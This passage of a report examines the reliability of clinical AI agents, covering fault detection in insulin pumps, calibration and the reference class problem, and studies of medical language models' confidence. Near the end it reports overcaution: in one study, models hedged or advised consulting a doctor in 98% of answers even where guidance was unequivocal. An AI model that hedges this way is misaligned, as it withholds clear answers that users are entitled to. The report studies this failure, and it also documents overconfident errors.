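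A model can forecast glucose well without having learned what insulin does. *Forecasting accuracy is not enough* (2026) points out that glucose changes slowly, so a neural network can forecast it over short periods mostly by copying recent readings. Such a model may predict the wrong response when someone changes the insulin dose. A clinical agent that recommends doses must predict that response correctly, so a low forecasting error is weak support for confidence in its recommendations.

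### Variation and missing causes

A model that fits a patient well one day can fit poorly the next. Bequette and colleagues describe a trial in which 15 patients stayed in hotels and ate, exercised and slept on roughly the same schedule, yet their glucose still varied widely. On the first day, one patient received too much insulin for a fast-absorbing meal, then exercised at 3 p.m. and needed extra carbohydrate to treat low glucose. Exercise at the same time the next day had little effect, although the amount of active insulin was similar.

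Some of this variation follows a daily rhythm that a model can include, but much of it doesn't. *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies* (2025) cites evidence that insulin needs deviate in unexpected ways as often as in expected ones. *Stochastic virtual population in type 1 diabetes* (2026) lists mood and stress among the influences that are difficult to model.

In *A Hybrid Automata Approach for Monitoring the Patient in the Loop*, Beneyto, Puig and colleagues (2021) tried to apply FDI to the patient as well as the equipment. They treat the patient as the system under control, a sensor who announces meals, and an actuator who eats the carbohydrate the software recommends. Four models run side by side, for meals, rest, exercise and recommended carbohydrate. Each gives a range of glucose values that allows for bounded errors, and the software rules out a model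 when the measurement falls outside its range. When several conditions fit the same pattern, the software can use the patient's announcements to choose between them.

In simulations with ten virtual adults, the system recognised all 20 exercise sessions. It also recognised 461 of 480 meals, but the patients had usually announced them, so the system mostly had to confirm them. When patients misjudged the carbohydrate in a meal by 60%, it detected only 73 of 160 errors (45.6%). Part of the reason is that the insulin controller corrects for such errors before they have much effect on glucose, so good control can make faults harder to detect.

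The system had no models for illness, stress, the menstrual cycle, sleep apnoea or medicines, all of which can change the body's response to insulin. Beneyto and colleagues say the main limitation of their approach is that it needs so many extra models. Combinations make the list longer, since ten conditions form 45 pairs. Two diseases can also cancel each other's effects. An infection usually raises the need for insulin, while failing kidneys remove insulin more slowly, which lowers the need. A patient with both might have nearly normal readings on the usual dose until the infection clears, and then the same dose would be too high.

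Sensors can also be less accurate for some groups of patients. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, tend to read too high in people with darker skin. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) mentions ventilators that adjust a patient's oxygen automatically from these readings. If such a ventilator is set to maintain a saturation of 94% and the oximeter reads three points too high, the ventilator will hold the true value at 91% while its error signal stays at zero. A blood sample will reveal the problem, but comparing oximeters that share the same bias won't.

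### What still works

Robust FDI can allow for some of this variation. If the effect of insulin varies by up to 30% in either direction, the 4 units in the earlier example should lower glucose by between 112 and 208 mg/dL. If the alarm sounds only when glucose falls by less than 112 mg/dL, this variation causes no false alarms. But the alarm is certain to catch a leak only if more than 46% of the insulin is lost, because on a day when insulin works 30% more strongly than expected, the remaining 54% still lowers glucose by 112 mg/dL. This may be acceptable for detecting a badly leaking infusion set, but a slow leak could go unnoticed for days.

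FDI works better when a device fault produces readings that the body could not. People sometimes roll onto their glucose sensor while asleep, and the pressure makes the reading drop. Bequette and colleagues report a detector that looks for readings that fall faster than blood glucose can. Over 1,125 nights of use outside hospital, it detected 88% of these events. Howsmon and colleagues suggest wearing a second sensor elsewhere on the body as another way to catch them.

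Automated insulin delivery is the strongest reason not to dismiss the engineering approach. These systems use glucose readings to adjust an insulin pump, and Escorihuela-Altaba and colleagues describe them as the standard of care for type 1 diabetes. In figures that Tyler and Jacobs collected for two commercial systems, patients' time in the target glucose range rose by 5 and 10 percentage points. Time with low glucose fell from 6.4% to 3.4% with one system and from 3.6% to 1.6% with the other.

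Automated insulin systems can work without a full diagnosis because they get a new glucose reading every few minutes. If glucose is higher than expected, whether from food or stress, the controller can add a little insulin, see what happens and adjust again. This works less well for problems that more insulin won't solve, such as a detached tube, and for sudden large disturbances. Escorihuela-Altaba and colleagues note that the systems perform much better overnight, when patients aren't eating or exercising. According to *Real-World safety, patient-reported outcomes, and glycemic metrics* (2026), every commercial system still relies on the patient to announce meals and physical activity. An agent that renews a blood-pressure prescription doesn't get such frequent readings and may not learn of a mistake for weeks.

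### A language model in control of the pump

A language model could in principle use information that a conventional controller ignores, such as a patient's remark that the skin around the infusion set is wet. *DiabAgent* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents based on five language models on 212 simulated tasks, each lasting three days. The score for glucose control ranged from 0 to 100 and combined time in a narrow target range, time with low glucose, and variability. In the main test, the agents received device readings and their own records but no reports of meals or other events. The agent using Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5 on average, compared with 71.2 for OpenAPS, an open-source insulin controller. The other four scored lower than OpenAPS.

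In one task, a simulated teenage girl had an infusion set that leaked repeatedly and a glucose sensor that sometimes read too high. The Claude agent used fingerstick tests to find the sensor error, but it repeatedly blamed the weak response to insulin on unreported food or changing insulin needs. It replaced the infusion set nearly 13 hours after the leak began, and insulin delivery recovered from 15% to 100%. When the leak returned on each of the next two days, the agent kept adding insulin and never replaced the set again. It requested 60 doses over the three days and scored 47, compared with 66 for OpenAPS.

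The researchers chose this case as one of three illustrations, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen. Still, the agent had found the right explanation once and failed to test it again when the same symptoms came back. Li and colleagues suggest giving agents explicit estimates of uncertainty and having them request measurements that could separate the possible causes.

They also varied the information available in a different leak scenario, with the agent making one decision an hour:

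| Information available | Score with a leak | Score with exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Device readings and the agent's own records | 55 | 82 |
| The same, plus meal times and carbohydrate | 60 | 96 |
| The same, plus free-text reports | 98 | 98 |

Meal data solved most of the problem in the exercise scenario but did little for the leak, where the free-text reports helped most. More frequent decisions helped less; with device readings alone, deciding every 15 minutes instead of every two hours raised the leak score by only 10.5 points. Each figure comes from a single run with one simulated patient. The reports could describe upcoming events, so the agent may have had to do little diagnosis of its own. Even so, the result suggests that an agent with an unexplained reading should seek a new kind of information before checking the same glucose data more often.

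### What regulators expect when automation fails

The FDA's guidance for closed-loop devices covers hazards from the patient and the user as well as the device. It warns of flawed algorithms, systems that are hard to understand, and automation bias. The guidance is not binding and leaves the specifics of machine learning to discussions between the manufacturer and the agency.

One of its safety concepts is the fallback mode, which a device enters when it stops automatic operation because it has detected a fault, according to the definition that the consultancy RegDesk reproduces. Existing closed-loop insulin systems return to a preset background rate of insulin if the automation fails, according to *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner*. One of them, Omnipod 5, also does so when glucose has been high for a set time.

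The preset rate has to suit the patient. Background insulin makes up about 30% to 50% of the daily total, so a wrong rate can leave glucose too high or too low for hours. A fallback that depends on detecting a fault also offers no protection until the fault is detected, which typically took the infusion-set detector between three and a half and five hours. Even then, the patient has to replace a leaking infusion set, because insulin delivered at the preset rate would leak out too.

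## Why can a model be calibrated on average and wrong about an individual patient?

Suppose a model gives each of 900 patients a 10% risk of having a heart attack in the next ten years, but 600 of them have a true risk of 5% and the other 300 have a true risk of 20%. The expected number of heart attacks is 600 × 0.05 + 300 × 0.20 = 90, or 10% of the group. The model is calibrated for the group, but its prediction is twice the true risk for two thirds of the patients and half the true risk for the rest.

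Suppose a clinical agent manages patients on its own when their predicted risk is below 15% and defers the others to a clinician. It won't defer any of the 900, even though the 300 high-risk patients account for 60 of the 90 expected heart attacks. The model's ECE would be zero, and its reliability diagram would look perfect. A second model that separated the two groups correctly would also have an ECE of zero, and its Brier score would be only slightly better, at 0.085 instead of 0.090.

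### Does a patient have one true risk?

The 5% is also an average, although the example treated it as each patient's true risk. About 30 of the 600 lower-risk patients will have a heart attack within ten years, and the other 570 won't. Someone who knew more about these patients at the start could divide them into smaller groups with different risks. With perfect foresight, every patient's risk would be either 0 or 1.

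The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described this difficulty in 1949, in a passage that *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes. To find the probability of a single event, we first have to place it in a class of similar events, and different classes give different probabilities. This is the reference class problem. In symbols, as *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) puts it, the problem arises when a patient belongs to two groups S₁ and S₂ and

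P(event | S₁) ≠ P(event | S₂)

Consider 400 patients, 100 in each row of this table:

| Patients | Heart attacks per 100 | Risk from model A (smoking only) | Risk from model B (kidney disease only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither smoke nor have kidney disease | 2 | 6% | 5% |
| Smoke only | 8 | 24% | 5% |
| Have kidney disease only | 10 | 6% | 25% |
| Smoke and have kidney disease | 40 | 24% | 25% |

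Both models are perfectly calibrated. Of the 200 smokers, 48 have a heart attack, which matches model A's prediction of 24%, and model B's prediction for the 200 patients with kidney disease is equally accurate. But for a smoker with healthy kidneys, model A predicts a risk of 24% and model B predicts 5%. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) describes such disagreements between valid medical risk models as well documented. It also shows that there is no unique way to distribute a population's risk among its members, and suggests that a patient may have no single true risk.

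Using both characteristics gives the smoker with healthy kidneys a risk of 8%. Each added characteristic makes the class fit the patient more closely but leaves fewer patients in it. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics produce more than a million combinations, so most classes would contain one patient or none.

*Reviving Frequentism* (2021) explains that the philosopher Alan Hájek separates the metaphysical question of whether there is a correct reference class from the epistemological question of whether anyone could know which it is. Hájek thinks the epistemological problem will remain under every interpretation of probability.

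In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) reverses the usual approach by starting with individual risks and working out what they imply about frequencies in groups. The resulting risks are essentially unique, but only relative to a specified body of information, and they are usually impossible to compute. One of his examples is the actress Angelina Jolie, whose doctors estimated that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer because she carried a faulty BRCA1 gene. She added that the risk is different for each woman. On Dawid's account, a patient's risk could be 10% given their dispensing record and 20% given the same record plus a kidney test, without either figure being wrong. A clinical agent should therefore state what information its confidence depends on.

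Data can still settle some disagreements between models. Models A and B differ most about smokers with healthy kidneys, so an evaluator can check that group. Eight in 100 of them have a heart attack, so model A is wrong by 16 percentage points and model B by 3. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) develops this idea into a general procedure. If two models differ substantially about many people, those cases provide evidence against at least one model, and its developer can use that evidence to improve it.

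### Calibrating many groups at once

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* argues that the reference class problem isn't really a problem, because we can choose a prediction method that is calibrated on the groups we care about. This is practical advice, though someone still has to choose the groups. Multicalibration makes the choice less restrictive by requiring calibration in many overlapping groups at the same time:

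P(event | prediction = p, patient is in G) = p

for every group G in a chosen collection and every prediction p, within a small tolerance. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proposed it as a protection against discrimination, and proved that a suitable predictor exists for any collection of large groups. The predictor needn't be much more complex than the descriptions of the groups.

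The algorithm looks for a group in which patients with the same prediction have an average outcome that differs from it, changes their prediction to match that average, and repeats the search. Suppose it starts by predicting the overall risk of 15% for all 400 patients in the example, and the groups are smokers, non-smokers, patients with kidney disease, and patients without it.

| Patients | Heart attacks per 100 | Initial prediction | After correcting for smoking | After correcting for kidney disease |
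|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 15% | 6% | 2% |
| Smoke only | 8 | 15% | 24% | 8% |
| Kidney disease only | 10 | 15% | 6% | 10% |
| Both | 40 | 15% | 24% | 40% |

The smokers' average is 24%, so the algorithm raises their prediction by 9 points to 24% and lowers the non-smokers' by 9 points to 6%. It then checks patients with kidney disease separately at each prediction. The actual rate is 40% among those at 24% and 10% among those at 6%, so it corrects both predictions. After it does the same for patients without kidney disease, all four predictions are right, even though the collection of groups never included one such as "smokers with healthy kidneys". That won't always happen, because patients with different risks can still share a prediction in every group.

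The first correction made the prediction worse for smokers with healthy kidneys, moving it from 15% to 24% when their actual rate is 8%, but it improved the predictions overall. Each correction lowers the Brier score by the share of patients it affects multiplied by the square of the change, which for the smokers is 0.5 × 0.09² ≈ 0.004. The score can't go below zero, so the algorithm eventually stops. If it only makes corrections of at least 5 points that affect at least 5% of patients, each one lowers the score by at least 0.000125, so a starting score of 0.1275 allows at most 1,020 corrections.

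The groups, like ECE bins, have to be large because observed rates in small groups vary by chance. In a group of 50 patients who each have a 10% risk, the observed rate could be 2% or 18%, and adjusting an accurate 10% prediction to match it would make the prediction worse.

Multicalibration also covers only groups that the algorithm can define from recorded data. Suppose the 300 high-risk patients in the opening example differ from the other 600 only in not taking their tablets. If the record doesn't show this, the algorithm can't distinguish them from the others, however many groups it checks. Late refills might identify some of them, but not those who collect their tablets and don't take them.

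### Moving to another hospital or another year

A model can also lose its calibration when it moves to a place where the disease is more or less common. Suppose that 10% of patients at one hospital develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and that a calibrated model gives patients with certain signs a 50% risk. At a second hospital, only 5% develop sepsis. If the signs are just as common as before in patients with sepsis, and in patients without it, the odds change in proportion to the overall odds:

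new odds = 1 × (5/95) ÷ (10/90) = 0.47

This corresponds to a risk of 32%, so the model's prediction of 50% is now much too high. The AUROC stays the same, so a hospital that checks only discrimination would miss the problem.

A model's calibration can also worsen over time at one institution. In *Calibration Drift in Regression and Machine Learning Models for Acute Kidney Injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models from 2003 admissions to US Veterans Affairs hospitals and tested them on admissions from the following nine years. The models still ranked patients about as well as before, but all seven increasingly overestimated the risk of kidney injury.

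Discrimination can also deteriorate. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a sepsis model made by Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Hundreds of US hospitals had already adopted the model. Its AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported, and its calibration was also poor. At an alert threshold in Epic's recommended range, the model gave alerts in 18% of stays. Only 12% of those alerts were correct, and the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

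A later study at the same hospital suggests that even the 0.63 may have overstated the model's skill. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) found a similar AUROC of 0.62 when they counted all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When they counted only predictions made before clinicians began acting on a suspicion of sepsis, the AUROC fell to about chance level. Some of the model's apparent skill probably came from data that reflected the clinicians' suspicions.

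### How treatment and testing distort outcomes

Clinicians also affect the outcomes that evaluators use to judge a model. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 1,000 patients each have a 20% risk of a heart attack without treatment. Their clinicians prescribe a drug that halves the risk, and 100 patients have heart attacks instead of 200. In the records, the model seems to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two.

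If the developer lowers the prediction from 20% to 10% to match the observed rate, and clinicians prescribe the drug only when the risk is above 15%, the next 1,000 patients will go untreated and about 200 will have heart attacks. The 20% was calibrated for risk without treatment, and the 10% for risk under the care patients were receiving at the time. An agent that chooses between treatments needs a separate prediction for each option, but each patient's record contains the outcome of only one. Randomised trials can provide the comparison, but only as averages over groups.

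Deferral creates a similar problem. Suppose an agent hands over its 100 most doubtful prescription renewals, and physicians correct 30 that would have been harmful. If evaluators look only at the final prescriptions, all 100 look safe and the deferrals seem unnecessary. Evaluators also need a record of what the agent would have done without the physicians.

Some outcomes are missing because nobody looked for them. Suppose 1,000 patients have a swollen leg, which can be a sign of a blood clot. Clinicians scan the 200 who worry them most and find 40 clots. Among the 800 patients they don't scan, another 16 have clots. The true rate is 56 in 1,000, or 5.6%, but the records can give two different answers:

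| How the developer treats unscanned patients | Apparent rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 40 ÷ 200 = 20% | The model overestimates risk when an agent uses it for everyone |
| Counts them as healthy | 40 ÷ 1,000 = 4% | The model underestimates risk, especially in patients like the 16 with missed clots |

Both models could appear perfectly calibrated in further records collected in the same way. The evaluators could scan a random 100 of the 800, but they would expect to find only two clots and have about a 12% chance of finding none. In ynet's *שואלים את הצ'אט אם להיבדק?*, the family doctor and AI researcher Dean Ariel points out that nobody can know what a test would have found if it was never done.

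### When clinicians disagree

Clinicians sometimes disagree about the right answer even when the evaluator has all the relevant records. Suppose three of five physicians would send a patient to the emergency department and two would have the patient see a doctor within 48 hours. An agent that recommends the emergency department with 95% confidence scores well if the evaluator counts the majority view as correct. But if confidence should match the share of physicians who agree, it should be about 60%.

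*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin et al., 2026) compared the spread of answers from 12 language models with the spread of physicians' opinions. Five emergency physicians rated each case on a four-level scale of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department immediately. They disagreed enough on 217 cases for the researchers to classify those cases as ambiguous. Each model was then asked about each case five times. No model closely matched the physicians, and the models' answers were generally more concentrated on one level. To reproduce the physicians' distribution, a model's answers would have to move by an average of 0.82 to 0.96 of a level, depending on the model.

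Some of that difference is chance, because the comparison used only five answers from the model and five from physicians. If both were evenly divided between two neighbouring levels, samples of five would still differ by about 0.25 of a level on average, and by more if the answers were more spread out. The study also measured how much the answers varied when the researchers repeated the question, which may not match the confidence a model states when asked.

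The models may be better at describing a disagreement than at reflecting it in their answers. Linzmayer and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the physicians' ratings and asked it to identify the main source of uncertainty and choose one level. A physician reviewed 20 of the most disputed cases and rated the model's descriptions 4.75 out of 5 on average, but agreed with its choice in only ten cases and with the panel's median choice in six.

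Other disagreements are about values. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) point out that principles such as respecting a patient's choices and acting for the patient's benefit often conflict, which can sharply divide reasonable physicians. If a patient refuses a treatment that would probably prolong their life, better outcome data won't show which principle should come first. An agent can have calibrated confidence that the treatment would work, or that this patient would accept it, but "the probability that treating is right" has no clear meaning until someone decides whose values count.

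### Unnecessary tests and conflicting guidelines

A study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, which Ben-Gurion University announced in October 2026, shows how much a disputed standard can affect a measured error rate. Ariel, Guy Laban and Stav Andelman tested six commercial models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on 225 invented scenarios based on 15 recommendations from Choosing Wisely, a campaign against tests and treatments of little value. According to UA.News' *Israeli study finds AI advised unnecessary ultrasounds in 42.8% of responses*, each recommendation had ten scenarios where the right answer was to do nothing and five where the patient needed the test or treatment. For example, a young man whose back hurts after moving furniture doesn't need a scan, but a woman with a history of breast cancer and new back pain at night may need one.

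The researchers put each scenario to each model three times, which produced 4,050 answers. The models wrongly advised against necessary care in 0.6% of cases and recommended unnecessary care in 5.4%. The counts in this table follow from the study's design and its published percentages:

| Scenarios in which the patient needed no test or treatment | Answers | Unnecessary recommendations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
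| Ultrasound for a small thyroid nodule found by accident | 180 | 77 | 42.8% |
| Routine electrocardiogram (ECG) for a low-risk patient | 180 | 51 | 28.3% |
| The other 13 recommendations | 2,340 | 18 | 0.8% |
| All 15 recommendations | 2,700 | 146 | 5.4% |

Two recommendations account for 128 of the 146 errors (88%). UA.News reports that the American Thyroid Association and the American College of Radiology give different advice about when small nodules need an ultrasound, so an evaluator who followed different guidance could count many of the 77 thyroid errors as correct. Most of the unnecessary ECG recommendations were for patients who had described palpitations, which ynet notes might justify the test. Without the thyroid scenarios, the rate of unnecessary recommendations would be 2.7%, about half the published figure.

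The models also disagreed with one another. In *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests* (Swan, 2026), Laban said that one model recommended unnecessary tests less than 10% of the time and another 80% of the time on the same disputed scenarios. Yet ynet reports that each model rarely changed its answer when the researchers repeated a question. A developer who estimated confidence from how consistently one model answers could therefore get a high value even where the experts disagree. Comparing several models would be more likely to expose the dispute, although models trained on similar texts could share the same mistake.

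The study didn't measure the models' confidence, so it can't show whether they were less certain about the disputed cases. The researchers wrote each scenario as a single English prompt, in neutral language and from a doctor's point of view. Báo Mới's *AI y tế 'thà chữa thừa còn hơn bỏ sót'* reports that another AI system graded the answers before physicians reviewed them. With only 15 recommendations, the overall error rate also depends heavily on which topics the researchers chose.

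When guidelines conflict, an agent could name the one it is following and give its confidence that its recommendation complies with it. The choice of guideline may have to depend on the country. *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* describes 30 test cases in which US advice about brain and spine imaging conflicts with another country's, so the same scan can be right in one country and wrong in the other.

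Adding a warning to every answer wouldn't help clinicians find the disputed cases. *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models’ Responses to Preventive Care Queries* compared models' answers with official US recommendations on preventive care. In the first wave of tests, AI raters classified 98% of the answers as equivocating or advising the user to seek more information or a consultation. The models often did this even when the official recommendation was unequivocal. Advice to see a doctor may be sensible for a patient, but if it appears in nearly every answer, clinicians can learn almost nothing from it about which answers are in doubt.

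## How well calibrated are today's medical language models?

The simplest way to get a confidence rating from a language model is to ask for one. Researchers call this rating verbalised confidence. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested each of six models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 100 from each of 20 medical specialties. The questions came from MedMCQA, a collection based on Indian medical entrance exams. After each answer, the researchers asked the model to rate its certainty from 0 to 100.

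| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5 mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5 nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but ranked fifth for calibration because it was overconfident. The difference in calibration between the top two models means little because each ECE is an average over specialties with only 100 questions each. In a bin of 25 answers that are right 90% of the time, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.05. Much of the error measured for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 could therefore be sampling noise, but noise is a less plausible explanation for GPT-4o's ECE of 0.127.

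Averaged over the six models, ECE ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. Boie and colleagues suggest that the correct answers in preventive medicine may be more ambiguous, but they didn't control for the difficulty or style of the questions. They also interpret an ECE of 0.10 as at least one confidently wrong answer in ten, which doesn't follow because an underconfident model can have the same ECE.

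A second study, *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026), found a similar difference between GPT-5 and GPT-4o on 500 MedMCQA questions. GPT-5 was right 83% of the time with an average confidence of 81%, while GPT-4o was right 78% of the time with an average confidence of 91%. The researchers set the threshold for high confidence at 80%, and 3.4% of GPT-5's answers were wrong despite high confidence, compared with 18% of GPT-4o's. Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, was right on half the questions with an average confidence of 99%.

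### Models released in 2026

Boie and colleagues tested no model released in 2026, but Nazzal (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.5, in an August preprint, *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*. The model had to decide whether an invented patient's memory problems came from probable Alzheimer's disease or from depression. It was right in all 108 trials that had a definite answer, but its average confidence was 79%, so it was underconfident by 21 percentage points. An agent that used GPT-5.5 and deferred whenever confidence fell below 80% would defer many cases that it would have got right. Because the model made no mistakes, the test can't show whether its confidence would be lower when it is wrong.

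*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested more of the recent models, though not on medicine. Claude Opus 4.6 had an ECE of 0.069, about half that of its predecessor, Opus 4.5 (0.141). Gemini 3.1 Pro had an ECE of 0.086, but the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had 0.344, so recent models are not always well calibrated.

### From exam questions to images

A model that is well calibrated on exam questions can be badly calibrated on a different medical task. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, gave four models 94 multiple-choice cases from a Korean ultrasound society's website. The cases included ultrasound images and sometimes other scans. Three of the models had also taken Boie and colleagues' test:

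| Model | Accuracy, exam questions | ECE, exam questions | Accuracy, ultrasound cases | ECE, ultrasound cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 0.063 | 67% | 0.176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89% | 0.060 | 49% | 0.340 |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 0.127 | 44% | 0.468 |

The ultrasound figures use the confidence stated with each model's first answer. The prompts differed and 94 cases is a small sample, but the increase for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is too large to be chance. The fourth model, Gemini 3 Pro, was the most accurate at 74% and had an ECE of 0.208. Han and colleagues also asked each question 20 times and combined the stated confidence with how often the model repeated its answer. This reduced GPT-5's ECE to 0.098 and Claude's to 0.192. They devised the combined score on the same 94 cases, so it still needs testing on new ones.

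An August 2026 study, *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, tested how well ChatGPT and Gemini could detect heart attacks caused by a blocked artery from recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Gemini's average confidence was 93.9% when it was right and 92.7% when it was wrong. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.400. Reporting 50% for every patient would have scored 0.25, and ChatGPT did only slightly better than that, at 0.230.

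Models trained for one narrow task can be much better calibrated. In *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026), researchers trained versions of BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to find inconsistencies in scan reports. The versions with at least six layers had ECEs of about 0.03. The general-purpose models Gemma and Llama were extremely confident in nearly every prediction but much less accurate than that confidence implied. A clinical agent could use a small trained model for a check like this, though a version with only four layers had an ECE of 0.165.

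The choice of metric can also change which model ranks higher. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models*, which covers blistering diseases of the mouth, Claude had the better Brier score (0.047 against 0.056), but Gemini had the better ECE (0.083 against 0.251).

### Earlier models

*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 older models on 655 licensing-exam questions, each worded three ways, for a total of 1,965 items. Average confidence was 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones. The largest difference for any model in the results table was about 6 percentage points, for Llama 3 70B. Less accurate models also tended to be more confident. GPT-3.5 was right 49% of the time with a confidence of about 82%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 74% of the time with a confidence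 of 70%.

Omar and colleagues found GPT-4o underconfident, with an average confidence of 63% and an accuracy of 74%. Tahermazandarani and colleagues found it overconfident, with 91% confidence and 78% accuracy. The two studies used different questions and different instructions. Omar and colleagues asked for a confidence in each of the four options, adding up to 100%, whereas Tahermazandarani and colleagues asked for a single number. A developer therefore needs to measure calibration with the exact prompt the agent will use.

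Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) compared verbalised confidence with token probability in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*. Token probability is the probability a model assigns to the letter of its answer when generating it. They tested nine models on about 2,500 questions from the US medical licensing exam. Token probability had the better Brier score for every model. It was also much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.87, compared with 0.51 to 0.70 for verbalised confidence.

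The best model, GPT-4o, answered 89% of questions correctly. Its Brier score was 0.10 with verbalised confidence and 0.09 with token probability. Reporting 89% confidence for every question would also have scored about 0.10, so by this measure GPT-4o's verbalised confidence was no more useful than knowing its overall accuracy.

Developers can't always use token probabilities, the better signal. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini because the models' interfaces didn't provide them at the time, and Tahermazandarani and colleagues couldn't get them for GPT-5.

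Older models did worst on images. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* reports 2,298 predictions about fractures in children's wrist X-rays. Verbalised confidence had an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.52 for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is about chance. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images.

### Errors that the average hides

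Nazzal's dementia study used 45 invented cases, each worded three ways. Most of its results concern GPT-4.1 nano, a small, older model. In the 108 trials with a definite answer, the model was right 93.5% of the time, but its confidence averaged 78.4%, so it was underconfident by 15.1 percentage points on average. Its ECE was also 0.151, which is possible only if the model was not overconfident in any confidence bin.

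But five of the model's seven errors came from cases in which moderate evidence of Alzheimer's disease conflicted with signs of depression. On these cases, its average confidence was 72.8%, but it was right only 44.4% of the time. The reliability diagram doesn't show this because it groups these cases with others of similar confidence, nearly all of which the model got right.

The 44.4% represents four correct answers in only nine trials, which were three cases each worded three ways. Even if all nine trials were independent, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 14% to 79%. The result justifies testing more cases with conflicting evidence, but it isn't a reliable estimate of the error rate. Results from all 135 trials point in the same direction, since leaving out information lowered the model's confidence by about 5 percentage points, while adding conflicting information had no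 measurable effect.

Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, examined clinically significant errors separately. They generated 2,000 questions that patients might ask about 200 real radiology reports. Three models answered each one twice, once with the patient's age, sex, race and insurance and once without, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Of the 146 answers with clinically significant errors, 129 (88%) had a confidence of at least 8.

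That figure means less than it seems to, because the models rated nearly all their answers 8 or higher. The published error rates imply that GPT-4o mini did so about 99% of the time, so it is unsurprising that 106 of its 113 worst errors had those ratings. All seven of Grok 4's worst errors did too.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's low ratings were more informative. Only about 3% of its answers had a confidence rating below 8, but these included 10 of its 26 worst errors. A clinician who checked only those answers would have caught 38% of the worst errors and missed the other 16. The error counts are small, and another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded the answers. Radiologists reviewed 1,200 of its grades, and their final consensus matched 90.5% of them.

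### Questions without a right answer

Tahermazandarani and colleagues replaced the correct answer in each of their 500 exam questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". They counted a model as abstaining when it chose this option.

| Model | Average confidence, original questions | Average confidence, right answer removed | Abstained | Wrong with high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
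| GPT-5 | 81% | 69% | 19% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 86% | 38% | 43% |
| GPT-4o mini | 90% | 87% | 37% | 42% |
| Mistral 7B | 99% | nearly 100% | 24% | 76% |

The table leaves out Llama 3 8B because its published figures for this test contradict one another.

GPT-5 abstained half as often as GPT-4o, but its confidence fell more. An agent that deferred whenever its model abstained or had low confidence would give a wrong answer to 19% of these questions with GPT-5 and 43% with GPT-4o. But GPT-5's average confidence on the original questions was only 81%, so the same rule would probably also defer many correct answers.

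The test may underestimate the models. The questions still contained enough information to work out the answer, but that answer was missing from the list. A model that recognised this could reasonably reject "insufficient information" as false, and it had no "none of these" option to choose instead.

The researchers also added warnings to the original questions, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete. GPT-5's confidence fell by only about one percentage point under the strongest warning, which they consider a failure to respond to uncertainty. But they hadn't removed any details, and accuracy stayed about the same, so a well-calibrated model's confidence should have stayed about the same too.

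### Revising a judgement

Clinicians rarely get all the information about a patient at once. Script concordance tests, which medical schools have used for decades, measure how people revise their judgments as new information arrives. For example, a question might describe a patient with sudden chest pain and a suspected blood clot in the lung, then add that the patient has just returned from a long flight. Examinees rate how much this changes the likelihood of a clot, usually on a five-point scale, and get credit according to how many members of an expert panel chose the same answer.

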